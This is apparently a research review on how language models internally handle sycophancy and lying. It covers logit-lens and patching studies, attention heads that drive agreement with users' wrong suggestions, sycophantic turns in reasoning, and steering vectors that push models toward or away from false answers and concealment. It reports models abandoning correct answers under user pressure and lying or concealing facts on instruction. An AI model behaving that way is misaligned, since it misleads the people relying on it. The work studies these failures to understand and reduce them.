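The override account comes from work on false examples. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave models classification tasks in which the examples in the prompt had wrong labels. For example, a prompt might contain several positive film reviews labelled "negative" and then ask for the label of another. As *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) summarizes the work, the intermediate layers compute the correct label, and attention heads (components that carry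 information from one position in the text to another) in later layers then copy the wrong one from the examples.

False examples differ somewhat from a user's opinion. Several consistently wrong labels can look like a definition of the task, and repeating them may be a sensible way to continue the pattern. A sentence such as "I think the answer is B" names one answer to one question. So finding a late override with false examples doesn't establish that one happens with a user's opinion.

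Despite the title of their paper, Wang and colleagues' measurements fit poorly with a strict version of the override account, in which the correct answer first leads and then loses. They used the logit lens to compare the correct and the suggested option at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Neither option had a strong lead in the first ten layers. The correct option pulled ahead at around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt did contain one, the suggested option pulled ahead instead, and the model "never establishes a strong preference" for the correct one.

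They also swapped activations between the two runs, a technique called activation patching. Putting the plain run's activation into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%. In 47% of cases, the reverse swap made the model agree with an opinion that wasn't in its prompt. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, after which there is almost no calculation, so it comes close to exchanging the two outputs. The 47% is also close to Llama's ordinary rate of agreement. The experiment confirms that the last activation determines the answer, but it doesn't show where the opinion took effect.

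### Tracing the opinion layer by layer

Chen and colleagues patched every layer in turn. Besides the plain run and the run with a wrong opinion, they added a control run with no opinion, in which the correct answer and a wrong one swapped letters. The letter the model chooses changes in that run too, but only because the model still picks the correct answer, which now has a different letter.

They measured how far a patch restores the original letter with

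$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Here Δ is the logit difference between the letter from the plain run and the letter from the changed run, and ℓ is the patched layer. The target is the changed run that receives the patch. A result of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original lead. In the Washington example, the difference is +2.0 in the plain run and −0.8 with the suggestion, so a patch that raised it to +0.6 would score 0.5.

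When Llama's letters had changed places, patches had almost no effect up to layer 16, then a much larger one at layer 17. When the user had given an opinion, patches began to have an effect at around layer 12, so information about the opinion was already influencing the last position before the model retrieved an answer there. The logit lens doesn't detect this information because it isn't yet in a form that favours any output token.

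A few attention heads account for most of the models' agreement with the suggested answer. In Llama, replacing the output of four early heads with their output from the plain run cut agreement from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, it took ten heads to reach 18.6% and 23.0%. When Chen and colleagues moved the output of these heads from one trivia question to an unrelated one, it promoted the first question's suggested answer only about a fifth as much as the output of the later heads that retrieve answers. The early heads seem to pass on something like a pointer, which later layers use to look up the user's preferred answer.

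Joswin and colleagues interpret similar measurements as evidence that the hint erases the correct answer. The hinted option stays at least 0.05 more probable than the correct one from layer 17 onward in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 29 in Qwen3 8B. At these layers, the correct option's probability collapses under the physician's hint. In Llama and Gemma, Chen and colleagues saw the correct option's probability first rise clearly at the same layers when the prompt contained no opinion. The hint may therefore be preventing the model from retrieving the correct answer, leaving little to erase. The studies used different questions, so this match is only suggestive.

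The best evidence for erasure comes from probes trained to identify the correct letter from activations on prompts without a hint. Joswin and colleagues report that, on questions where Gemma flipped its answer, the accuracy of these probes fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after the critical layer, far below the 0.25 expected by chance. Taken at face value, this means the correct letter was readable from the hinted runs just before that layer, which favours an override. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that, before retrieval, the activation at the last position had almost no influence on which letter the model gave as correct.

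The low accuracy afterwards is only weak evidence that the activations no longer contain the correct answer. A probe trained on ordinary runs can succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to write. After a flip, that letter is the hinted one, so such a probe will be wrong almost every time, even if the information is still there. The correct option could still have the probe's second-highest score. Training a new probe on hinted runs, or comparing the existing probe's scores for the correct option and the wrong options that weren't hinted, would test whether the information is gone.

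Joswin and colleagues also measured how the physician's hint changed the model's activations, and added that change to the activations from the plain run. Adding each question's own change flipped 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted letter, while adding the average change over all questions flipped at most 7%. They conclude that the signal isn't a general tendency to trust experts. However, the hinted letter varied between questions, so averaging would largely cancel the part of the signal that is specific to a particular letter.

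### Detecting the error without favouring the answer

Pandey argues for a different kind of override, in which models detect the user's error but agree anyway. He compared attention heads in 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using one set of prompts in which a user's opinion was right or wrong and another of plain true or false statements. The heads whose output changed most in each set had a median overlap of 67%. Many of them are also involved when a model is instructed to lie.

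When he switched off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, its agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help the model resist wrong opinions. The evidence that switching them off leaves factual judgment intact is stronger for some models than for others. Qwen3 8B scored 50% both before and after, which is what guessing would give on true-or-false statements, so its score could not have shown a loss of factual judgment.

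A model could detect that a claim is wrong without favoring the right answer. For example, its activations could mark "Sydney" as a false answer to a question about Australia's capital even if it doesn't rank "Canberra" second. Pandey's experiments don't measure where the correct answer ranks after the model agrees with a wrong claim.

His layer-by-layer results also weaken the idea of a separate late override. He used the logit lens on three models to look for a mid-layer peak that later layers reduce. The peak was 127% above the final-layer value in Gemma 2 2B and 0% above it in Llama 3.1 70B, though the 70B model still agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time. In that model, at least, frequent sycophancy doesn't require later layers to reverse a preference visible in the middle layers.

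In Llama 3.3 70B, later training of the same base model cut agreement from 39% to 3.5%. Even so, 51 of the 72 top attention heads were still shared, compared with 57 before. The error signal seems to persist whether or not the model usually gives in, so finding it doesn't explain why a particular answer flips.

For models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues' account has the best experimental support, because their control separates the effect of the opinion from ordinary answer retrieval. Their account also matters for where the correct option ranks in the output. If the opinion redirects retrieval, the model may never bring the correct answer to the last position, and the correct option could score about the same as the other unsuggested options. If a late override only adds to the suggested option's score, the correct option should still rank second.

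### Doubt without an alternative

A user can also object without naming another answer, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" The model then has to choose a replacement itself.

Yao and colleagues measured how often models abandoned a correct answer after a plain objection, again dividing the questions into five groups by the size of the lead. In the group with the smallest leads, released chat models abandoned more than half of their answers, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned nearly all of its answers. In the group with the largest leads, they abandoned between 6% and 52%. The base models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their answers.

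Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", chat models changed their answers on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. A large lead did little to prevent switching in most of the models, but Qwen2.5 7B switched on only about a quarter of the questions with the largest leads.

Chen and colleagues found signs that a plain objection works differently inside the model from a named alternative. In Llama, the two shared only four of their ten most important early heads. Several of the others strongly encoded the correct answer after the objection, which suggests that they lower its score. Gemma had only 12 suitable questions, too few for this analysis.

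The two kinds of pressure should therefore affect the top-k list differently: a named alternative should mainly move that answer up, while a plain objection should move the correct answer down relative to all the others. Finding the correct answer at rank 3 or 4 after a plain objection would be evidence of suppression, even though none of the wrong answers had been suggested.

Second replies also introduce a bias. The conversation already contains the correct letter, in the model's first answer, and merely naming a letter makes it more probable. This gives the correct option an advantage over options that nobody has mentioned. A fair comparison would have to include mentions of the other letters too, or use questions the model first answered wrong to measure how much more probable a letter becomes once it has been written.

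### How the balance shifts during reasoning

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, and the correct answer can stop being the most likely one as they write. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tested four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. The user spent several turns describing personal worries or uncertainty and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least six of ten neutral attempts, so some errors on questions near that cutoff would have occurred without any pressure.

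After each sentence of the reasoning, he added "the answer is:" followed by each option and calculated how probable each option was. The log-odds between the correct answer and the suggested one show which the model favors at that point, and by how much.

In one example, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then asked what happens where tectonic plates meet and suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation". The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. The model's reasoning began well, and the balance was +5.4, meaning the correct answer was about 220 times as probable as the suggested one. In the fifth sentence, the model referred to the village and leaned toward the user's answer. The balance fell to −2.4, meaning the suggested answer was now 11 times as probable as the correct one.

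A list recorded after the final sentence would miss that earlier lead, as in the case of the actress Robin Tunney. The model wrote a sentence that favoured the user's answer, and all later scores depended on text that included that sentence, so it would be wrong to describe this as a late override inside the network.

To find such sentences systematically, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from before and after each sentence and compared how many ended correctly. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points. Of 101 Llama replies that agreed with the user, 87% contained at least one anchor. Only 13% of 408 correct replies contained a sentence with an equally large effect.

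Duszenko counts 1,462 anchors, or about 14 per sycophantic reply, which is hard to reconcile with this definition. Within one reply, the rises and falls in accuracy must add up to the total change from start to finish, which can't exceed 100 points. Fourteen falls of 50 points would need large recoveries between them, but he found only 360 sentences that raised accuracy by that much. The balance in individual replies is easier to interpret than these totals.

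He also argues that agreement builds up during the reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. Probes for sycophantic anchors were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% accurate at the anchor, compared with 50% for chance. For Llama, most of the improvement over chance came during the reasoning. But for the smallest Qwen model, accuracy was already 68% before the reasoning began and rose only to 77%, so much of the signal was present in the prompt.

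Feng and colleagues' measurements during the reasoning also show the balance changing as the model writes, although their reference answer isn't always correct. Duszenko always uses the correct answer as the reference, and he calculated probabilities for all four options, so his data could also show whether the correct answer stays ahead of the other unsuggested options after the balance turns negative.

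Written reasoning can retain the correct information even when the final letter is wrong. In an example from Joswin and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B had to predict the urine values of a diabetic patient who had gone without insulin. With and without a physician's wrong hint, it reasoned that acidity and ammonium would be high and bicarbonate low. It chose the option with those values when there was no hint, but with the hint it chose one that listed high bicarbonate, contradicting its own reasoning. In other examples, the hint changed the reasoning too. Qwen3 8B correctly linked a baby's caramel-like odour to maple syrup urine disease when there was no hint, but when a physician had suggested the treatment for a different disease, it attributed the odour to that disease.

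## When the model is told to lie or its activations are steered

An instruction to lie usually rules out only the correct answer, whereas a user who suggests Seattle gives the model a particular wrong one. The model can follow the instruction by lowering the correct token's score instead of raising a particular false token's. Asked to lie about Australia's capital, it might rank Canberra below Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, but that low rank wouldn't mean it lacked the fact. If it picked at random among five candidates, one of them correct, it would give the correct answer about a fifth of the time over many questions, so a model that almost never does must be using information about which answer is correct.

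### Canberra at one position, Melbourne at another

*Can LLMs Lie?* uses the logit lens to trace one such lie through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers request a one-word answer, tell the model to lie or deceive the user, and then ask for the capital of Australia. They also apply the lens to the layers at the chat markers that follow the question.

| Position | Top tokens in late layers | Top token in the last layer |
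|---|---|---|
| The question mark | Canberra | a marker that ends the user's turn |
| A marker that opens the reply's header | New York, Sydney or Perth | "assistant" |
| The last marker before the reply | Melbourne | Melbourne |

At the question mark, the last layer correctly predicts the next token, which is a marker. Canberra leads only in readings from earlier layers. The top-k list for the answer comes from the last layer at the last position, where Melbourne ranks first and Canberra could be second or far lower.

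The earlier reading is still informative. The instruction to lie comes before the question, so Llama had already processed it when its late layers favoured the correct city. Later positions can use that result, but the reading alone doesn't show that they do. Llama's layers also favour the upcoming answer at several earlier positions when nobody asks for a lie, so an early answer is not in itself a sign of lying.

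The paper doesn't report where the correct token ranks in the output, but one experiment limits its probability. The researchers selected questions on which the correct token had a probability above 0.9 without the instruction and below 0.1 with it. That limit leaves a wide range of possible ranks, since a token with a probability of 0.09 ranks 11th at worst, but one with a probability of 0.0001 could rank below thousands of others.

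On the same questions, switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary errors. The altered model could still produce the correct answers, but its output is weak evidence of how highly those answers ranked when the heads were active.

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, compared whole probability distributions over tokens. They kept only statements that the model completed correctly when told to be truthful and falsely when told to lie, according to their LessWrong summary of the same name. In the main test, on Zephyr 7B, the top token was less probable and the distribution was more spread out when the model was told to lie. They suggest this could be because a statement has more false completions than true ones. The difference was much weaker on a set of statements that the model completed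 correctly less often.

A flatter distribution leaves more probability for the tokens below the top one, but these measures don't show which tokens receive it. If "Rome" is the false answer to a question about the capital of France and it loses probability, "Paris" may gain some of it, or "Madrid" and "Berlin" may gain it all.

### True-or-false questions and the bias toward "False"

In earlier work with a simpler format, *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Llama 2 70B whether easy statements were true and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Accuracy could exceed 95% with their honest prompts but was often below 5% with the best lying prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

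As with lettered options, the format largely determines the correct token's rank, because when there are only two possible answers, the correct one will rank second nearly every time the model lies.

When the response had no fixed opening, several lying prompts made the model appear to favour "False" for all statements. Lies about true statements tended to begin with "False!", while lies about false statements more often began with filler such as "That's simple! Of course the statement is true". The first token therefore favoured "False" in both cases, which counts as lying about the true statements and answering correctly about the false ones. Averaging the two groups could give an accuracy near 50%, as if the model were guessing.

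Campbell and colleagues reduced the bias by writing the start of the model's reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". They also reported accuracy separately for true and false statements. Separate reporting is useful for steering too, since a vector that only makes "False" more probable will cause errors on true statements and prevent them on false ones.

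They then copied the output of 46 attention heads from the honest run into the lying run. Accuracy rose from 4.4% to 83.0% on the scientific facts they had used to select the heads, and from 3.1% to 72.1% on statements about companies. It stayed below 50% on inventions and chemical elements. The copied activations come from the honest run and may already encode the correct answer, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the correct answer ranked high in the lying run's original output.

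### How a steering vector is built and what it adds to a logit

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe a common way to build a steering vector. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations at one layer for each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h \leftarrow h + a\,v$$

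Here *μ* with a plus is the average for prompts that show the desired behaviour, *μ* with a minus is the average for the contrasting prompts, and *a* is the steering strength. Because *v* now stands for the steering vector, the formulas below use *t* for a token.

For lying, *Can LLMs Lie?* used 200 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a description of France's capital that deliberately names Berlin, and the second asks for a factual description. Using a variant of the subtraction above, the researchers found the main direction in which the paired activations differed and added it at six neighbouring layers.

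Suppose someone adds the vector just before the output layer. Leaving normalisation aside, a token *t* with output vector *u* then has the logit

$$z_t' = (h + a\,v)\cdot u_t = z_t + a\,(v \cdot u_t)$$

Steering changes each token's logit by the steering strength *a* times the inner product of the steering vector *v* and that token's output vector *u*. The logit difference between the correct token *c* and the false token *f* therefore changes by *a* times *v* · (*u* of *c* − *u* of *f*).

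The steered list in the Washington example could come from such a vector. Its inner products would be −0.4 for Olympia, 1.0 for Seattle, −0.05 for Tacoma and Spokane, and 0 for "the", and its strength would be 2:

| Token | *v* · *u* | Logit at *a* = 0 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | −0.40 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Seattle | 1.00 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Tacoma | −0.05 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
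| Spokane | −0.05 | 3.3 | 3.25 | 3.2 | 2.95 |
| the | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Seattle reaches rank 1 at a strength of about 1.4, and Olympia drops to rank 3 at about 6.9. This calculation doesn't involve the capital of Washington, and the same vector would raise Seattle's logit by the same amount after "The capital of France is". A changed top-k list may therefore reflect a direct change to certain words' logits, without any change in how the model represents the fact.

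Normalisation also affects the logits, because the network divides *h* by a measure of its length before the output layer. If steering makes *h* 1.5 times as long without favouring any token, the logits shrink by a third, which has the same effect as raising the temperature to 1.5. At very large strengths, the steering vector outweighs everything else in *h*, and the list of top-ranked tokens becomes nearly the same for every question.

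### Direct and indirect effects

A vector added at a middle layer also pushes the logits directly, because each later layer adds its own update to the running total and leaves the vector in place. The later layers also respond to the changed activations, which is a second, indirect route to the output. Gupta (2026), in *Liar, Liar*, a self-published derivation without experiments, writes the total for small pushes as

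$$\Delta z = \tilde{W} v + \tilde{W} M v$$

*W̃* contains the tokens' output vectors, corrected for normalisation, and *M* describes how the later layers respond to the push. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a steering vector works best where applying the output layer to its direction gives the target token a high weight. Across five models, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well different concepts could be steered. By contrast, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied a vector that makes a model backtrack in its reasoning. That vector didn't have significant positive projections onto words associated with backtracking, so its effect must have come mostly through later layers.

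The effect of a steering vector can depend on the layer where it is added. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, vectors added at most layers changed the final activations in similar ways, but a vector added at the last layer had a different effect. For a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the tokens closest to the last-layer vector included "So", "For", "To" and several other spellings of "to". Such a vector may help mainly by changing how the reply begins.

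The 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* added its vector almost as late, at layer 29 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. The vector came from 5,000 pairs of texts, one agreeing with a user's opinion and the other disagreeing. Adding it made answers to TruthfulQA less accurate, and subtracting it made them more accurate. In a comment, the author reported that the vector had a large positive inner product with tokens such as "agree" and a large negative one with "truth" and "honesty".

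With the vector added, the model said that fortune cookies came from "of course, China", that "of course, Mozart" composed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", and that the forbidden fruit was "of course, the apple". Another possible explanation, then, is that the vector promoted "of course" and a popular belief was the most natural continuation. Forcing the unsteered model to say "of course" would test this.

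A direct push towards certain tokens explains some errors much better than others. It can easily favour "False", the letter B or one chosen city, because the same token is wrong on many questions. It can't favour Seattle on one question, Sydney on the next and BMW on a third unless it favours something these tokens share, which could be their frequency. A vector that raised common names would produce different errors on different questions, and many would look as though the model had switched to a well-known misconception.

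### Tests that separate these effects

The most specific test removes the direct part. To keep a vector from directly changing the logit difference between the correct and the false token, a researcher subtracts its component along the difference between their output vectors:

$$v_\perp = v - \frac{v \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\,d, \qquad d = u_c - u_f$$

If the reduced vector has 80% of the original effect, most of that effect comes through later layers. If it has almost no effect, the original vector mainly changed the scores of those two words. Gupta extends the method to larger sets of tokens, but proves that no vector can have zero direct effect on the whole vocabulary. The set should therefore include every common spelling of both answers and the control tokens. An effect that remains doesn't prove that the model's belief changed, since later layers could respond to the vector by changing the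 style of the reply.

Researchers use random vectors of the same length as the steering vector to test whether any disturbance of that size would cause errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) included this control and also tested a vector perpendicular to the learned direction. On 617 TruthfulQA questions, the random vector lowered Qwen2 7B's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and the perpendicular vector lowered it by 0.3, but neither change was statistically significant.

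Random vectors are a poor control for direct pushes, though. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a random vector typically pushes a given token about 1/64 as hard as a vector of equal length aimed at that token. A vector built from an unrelated contrast is a stricter control. One commenter on *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* suggested contrasts such as big and small, because many TruthfulQA questions have two prominent answers and almost any push might switch the model between them.

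A single strength can also mislead. When logits change in proportion to the strength, the probability of token *t* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_t}{da} = p_t\left(s_t - \bar{s}\right), \qquad s_t = v \cdot u_t$$

Here *s* with a bar is the average push, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. This average rises with the steering strength, so a token with a moderate push becomes more probable at first and then less, as Olympia does when the temperature rises. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified model, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those within it. They also tested their predictions on eleven language models. Steering could therefore raise both Seattle and Olympia at low strength but only Seattle at high strength. Recording the list at several strengths, including negative ones, would show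 where the order changes.

Rephrasing the answers is the simplest of these checks. If a vector makes the model write "False" for true statements, a researcher can ask for "correct" or "incorrect" instead, or for the answer in another language. If the effect disappears with the new wording, it probably came from the original words.

### Steering toward false answers

Researchers who steer models toward falsehood mostly count wrong answers. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Llama answered honestly 20% of the time when prompted to lie. Also steering its activations toward lying reduced this to 0%. Steering at half that strength lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a separate test of general ability, from 61.3% to 57.1%. None of these figures measure where the correct answers ranked.

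*Truth Neurons* (2025) does report probabilities, but its method was not to add a vector. The researchers identified individual units associated with truthful answers and set their activations to zero, using an equal number of randomly chosen units as a control. The correct answers' probability fell by 22.1% on average. A drop of that proportion would take an answer from 0.50 to 0.39, and it could still rank first or second.

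*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) comes closer to the required measurement. It builds a steering vector by subtracting activations on neutral prompts from activations on prompts with a wrong suggestion. It then measures the correct answer's score minus the suggested answer's score, with and without steering. The researchers chose the layer, strength and sign that most increased this margin, to reduce errors. The same measurement would work for steering toward error, but finding the correct answer's rank would also require the other wrong answers' scores.

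### Models trained on false statements

Training can also make false answers more probable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. In most experiments, 99% of the pairs were true. The models first memorised the correct facts and gave them high probability even after a false statement. Later in training, they lowered the probability of the correct fact when the preceding statement was false.

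The paper also analyses a much simpler network mathematically. After a true statement, the correct answer to the next question ranks above every other token. After a false statement, it ties for first place with the correct answer to the first question. It also loses much of its probability, because the false statement makes the network's internal vector longer, and normalisation then shrinks the logits and flattens the distribution.

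The researchers don't expect large language models to work in exactly the same way, but they found a similar fall in probability in Llama 3 8B. The correct answer to a question was 4.55 times less probable after false statements about people's languages than after true ones. They then built a vector from the average difference between activations on true and false statements. Adding it at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false statements.

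When the probability of the correct answer falls by a factor of 4.55, its rank may or may not change. If it falls from 0.80 to 0.18 and the rest of the probability spreads over hundreds of tokens, the correct answer can still rank first. If one false language takes most of the probability, the correct one drops to rank 2 or lower. The paper's probabilities for the correct answer don't distinguish these cases.

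*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained larger models directly on incorrect responses and then steered them in both directions. These are the shares of responses scored as incorrect, based on 60 responses per setting:

| Model | *a* = −2 | *a* = −1 | *a* = 0 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
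| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% |

The share of incorrect responses was higher both when the vector was added and when it was subtracted than without steering. If the vector represented dishonesty, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects. With 60 responses, the standard error of each figure is about 5 to 6 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. Some steered output was incoherent, and the scoring method compared texts by similarity, so it could count nonsense as an incorrect answer. The researchers conclude that the results are not reliable evidence for or against a causal role for the vector.

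Rank also has to be interpreted differently when a model has been trained on false facts. Training may have raised the false answer's rank while leaving the correct answer close to it, or it may have replaced the correct association with the false one. Comparing the correct answer with control tokens before and after training would help distinguish these possibilities. Running the trained model without steering isn't enough, because training has changed the model itself.

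### Steering toward honesty

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tried to reduce false answers. They used MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked about a fact under neutral conditions and then pressured to say something false. The model counts as honest if its statement under pressure agrees with its neutral answer.

They ran each model on prompts telling it to act honestly or dishonestly and took the main direction of the difference at every layer. One method added the vector at a single layer. The other spread it over many layers, with a strength at layer ℓ of

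$$a_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

*m* is the middle layer, where the push is strongest, and σ controls how quickly it weakens toward the first and last layers. The scores were:

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
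| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

Spreading the honesty vector over several layers raised every model's score. Steering at a single layer lowered the scores of two models, even though the researchers had chosen the layer and strength on a separate part of the benchmark. In a control that distributed the same total strength randomly over the layers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.6 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.8. This control tests where to apply the vector, but testing whether its direction matters would still require a random vector.

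Steering can also make a model more honest when its prompt tells it to lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, it raised Llama's honesty from 20% to 60%. Glover, who founded the company that did the work, summarises its paper in the post *Caught and Corrected* and reports that steering can also override an instruction to conceal something. In four models, it raised the share of honest responses from between 0% and 7% to between 77% and 99%, as judged by another language model. With an instruction to answer honestly, only 1% to 11% of responses were honest. Steering too strongly made replies incoherent, and the steering vector worked at only three to nine layers in each model, although a probe could detect deception at many more.

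When steering restores a correct answer, it shows that the altered network can produce that answer from its weights and the prompt, but not that the answer ranked high before steering. Steering could have lifted the answer from rank 2, or it could have cancelled an instruction to lie early enough for later layers to retrieve an answer that had been thousands of places down. The second possibility is especially plausible for instructed lies, because the instruction itself may have pushed the correct token down.

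It also matters whether the fact is in the prompt. In Glover's scenarios, the prompt contains the information that the model conceals, such as an error rate of 12.0%, so the model can reply honestly without recalling anything from training. MASK's neutral questions show what a model says without pressure, but the answer that ranks first then may have any rank under pressure.

Anyone who can steer a model's activations can also save its logits from a run without steering. Those logits show the correct answer's original rank, so there is no need to infer it from whether steering succeeds.

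### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports how often the correct answer ranks second, or above comparable wrong answers, after an instruction or a vector has made a language model answer falsely. A direct test would need the following steps:

1. Select several hundred questions with open, one-word answers that the model answers correctly under several neutral wordings. Choose eight comparable wrong answers for each question in advance.
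2. Build a steering vector from different questions, so that it can't contain the test answers.
3. Fix the opening of the reply and save all logits at the first answer token in four runs: neutral, told to lie, steered toward error, and steered with a random vector of equal length.
4. Repeat the steered run at several strengths in both directions, and with the direct effect on the correct, false and control tokens removed.
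5. For every answer that becomes false, record the correct token's rank in the full vocabulary and among the control tokens.
6. Force the correct token and some controls, then let the model complete each answer with steering on and again with it off.

If the order were random, the correct answer would rank above all eight controls 11% of the time. A much higher share would mean that the correct answer still ranks above plausible alternatives. A much lower share would also be evidence that the model knows the answer, because the model would be lowering the rank of the correct answer in particular. A study that recorded only whether the final answer was true would miss both results.

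Runs in which the model is told to lie don't require access to its activations. A service that returns the top 20 tokens would be enough to find the correct answer whenever it is among them. Researchers could start with these runs and use open models for the steered ones.
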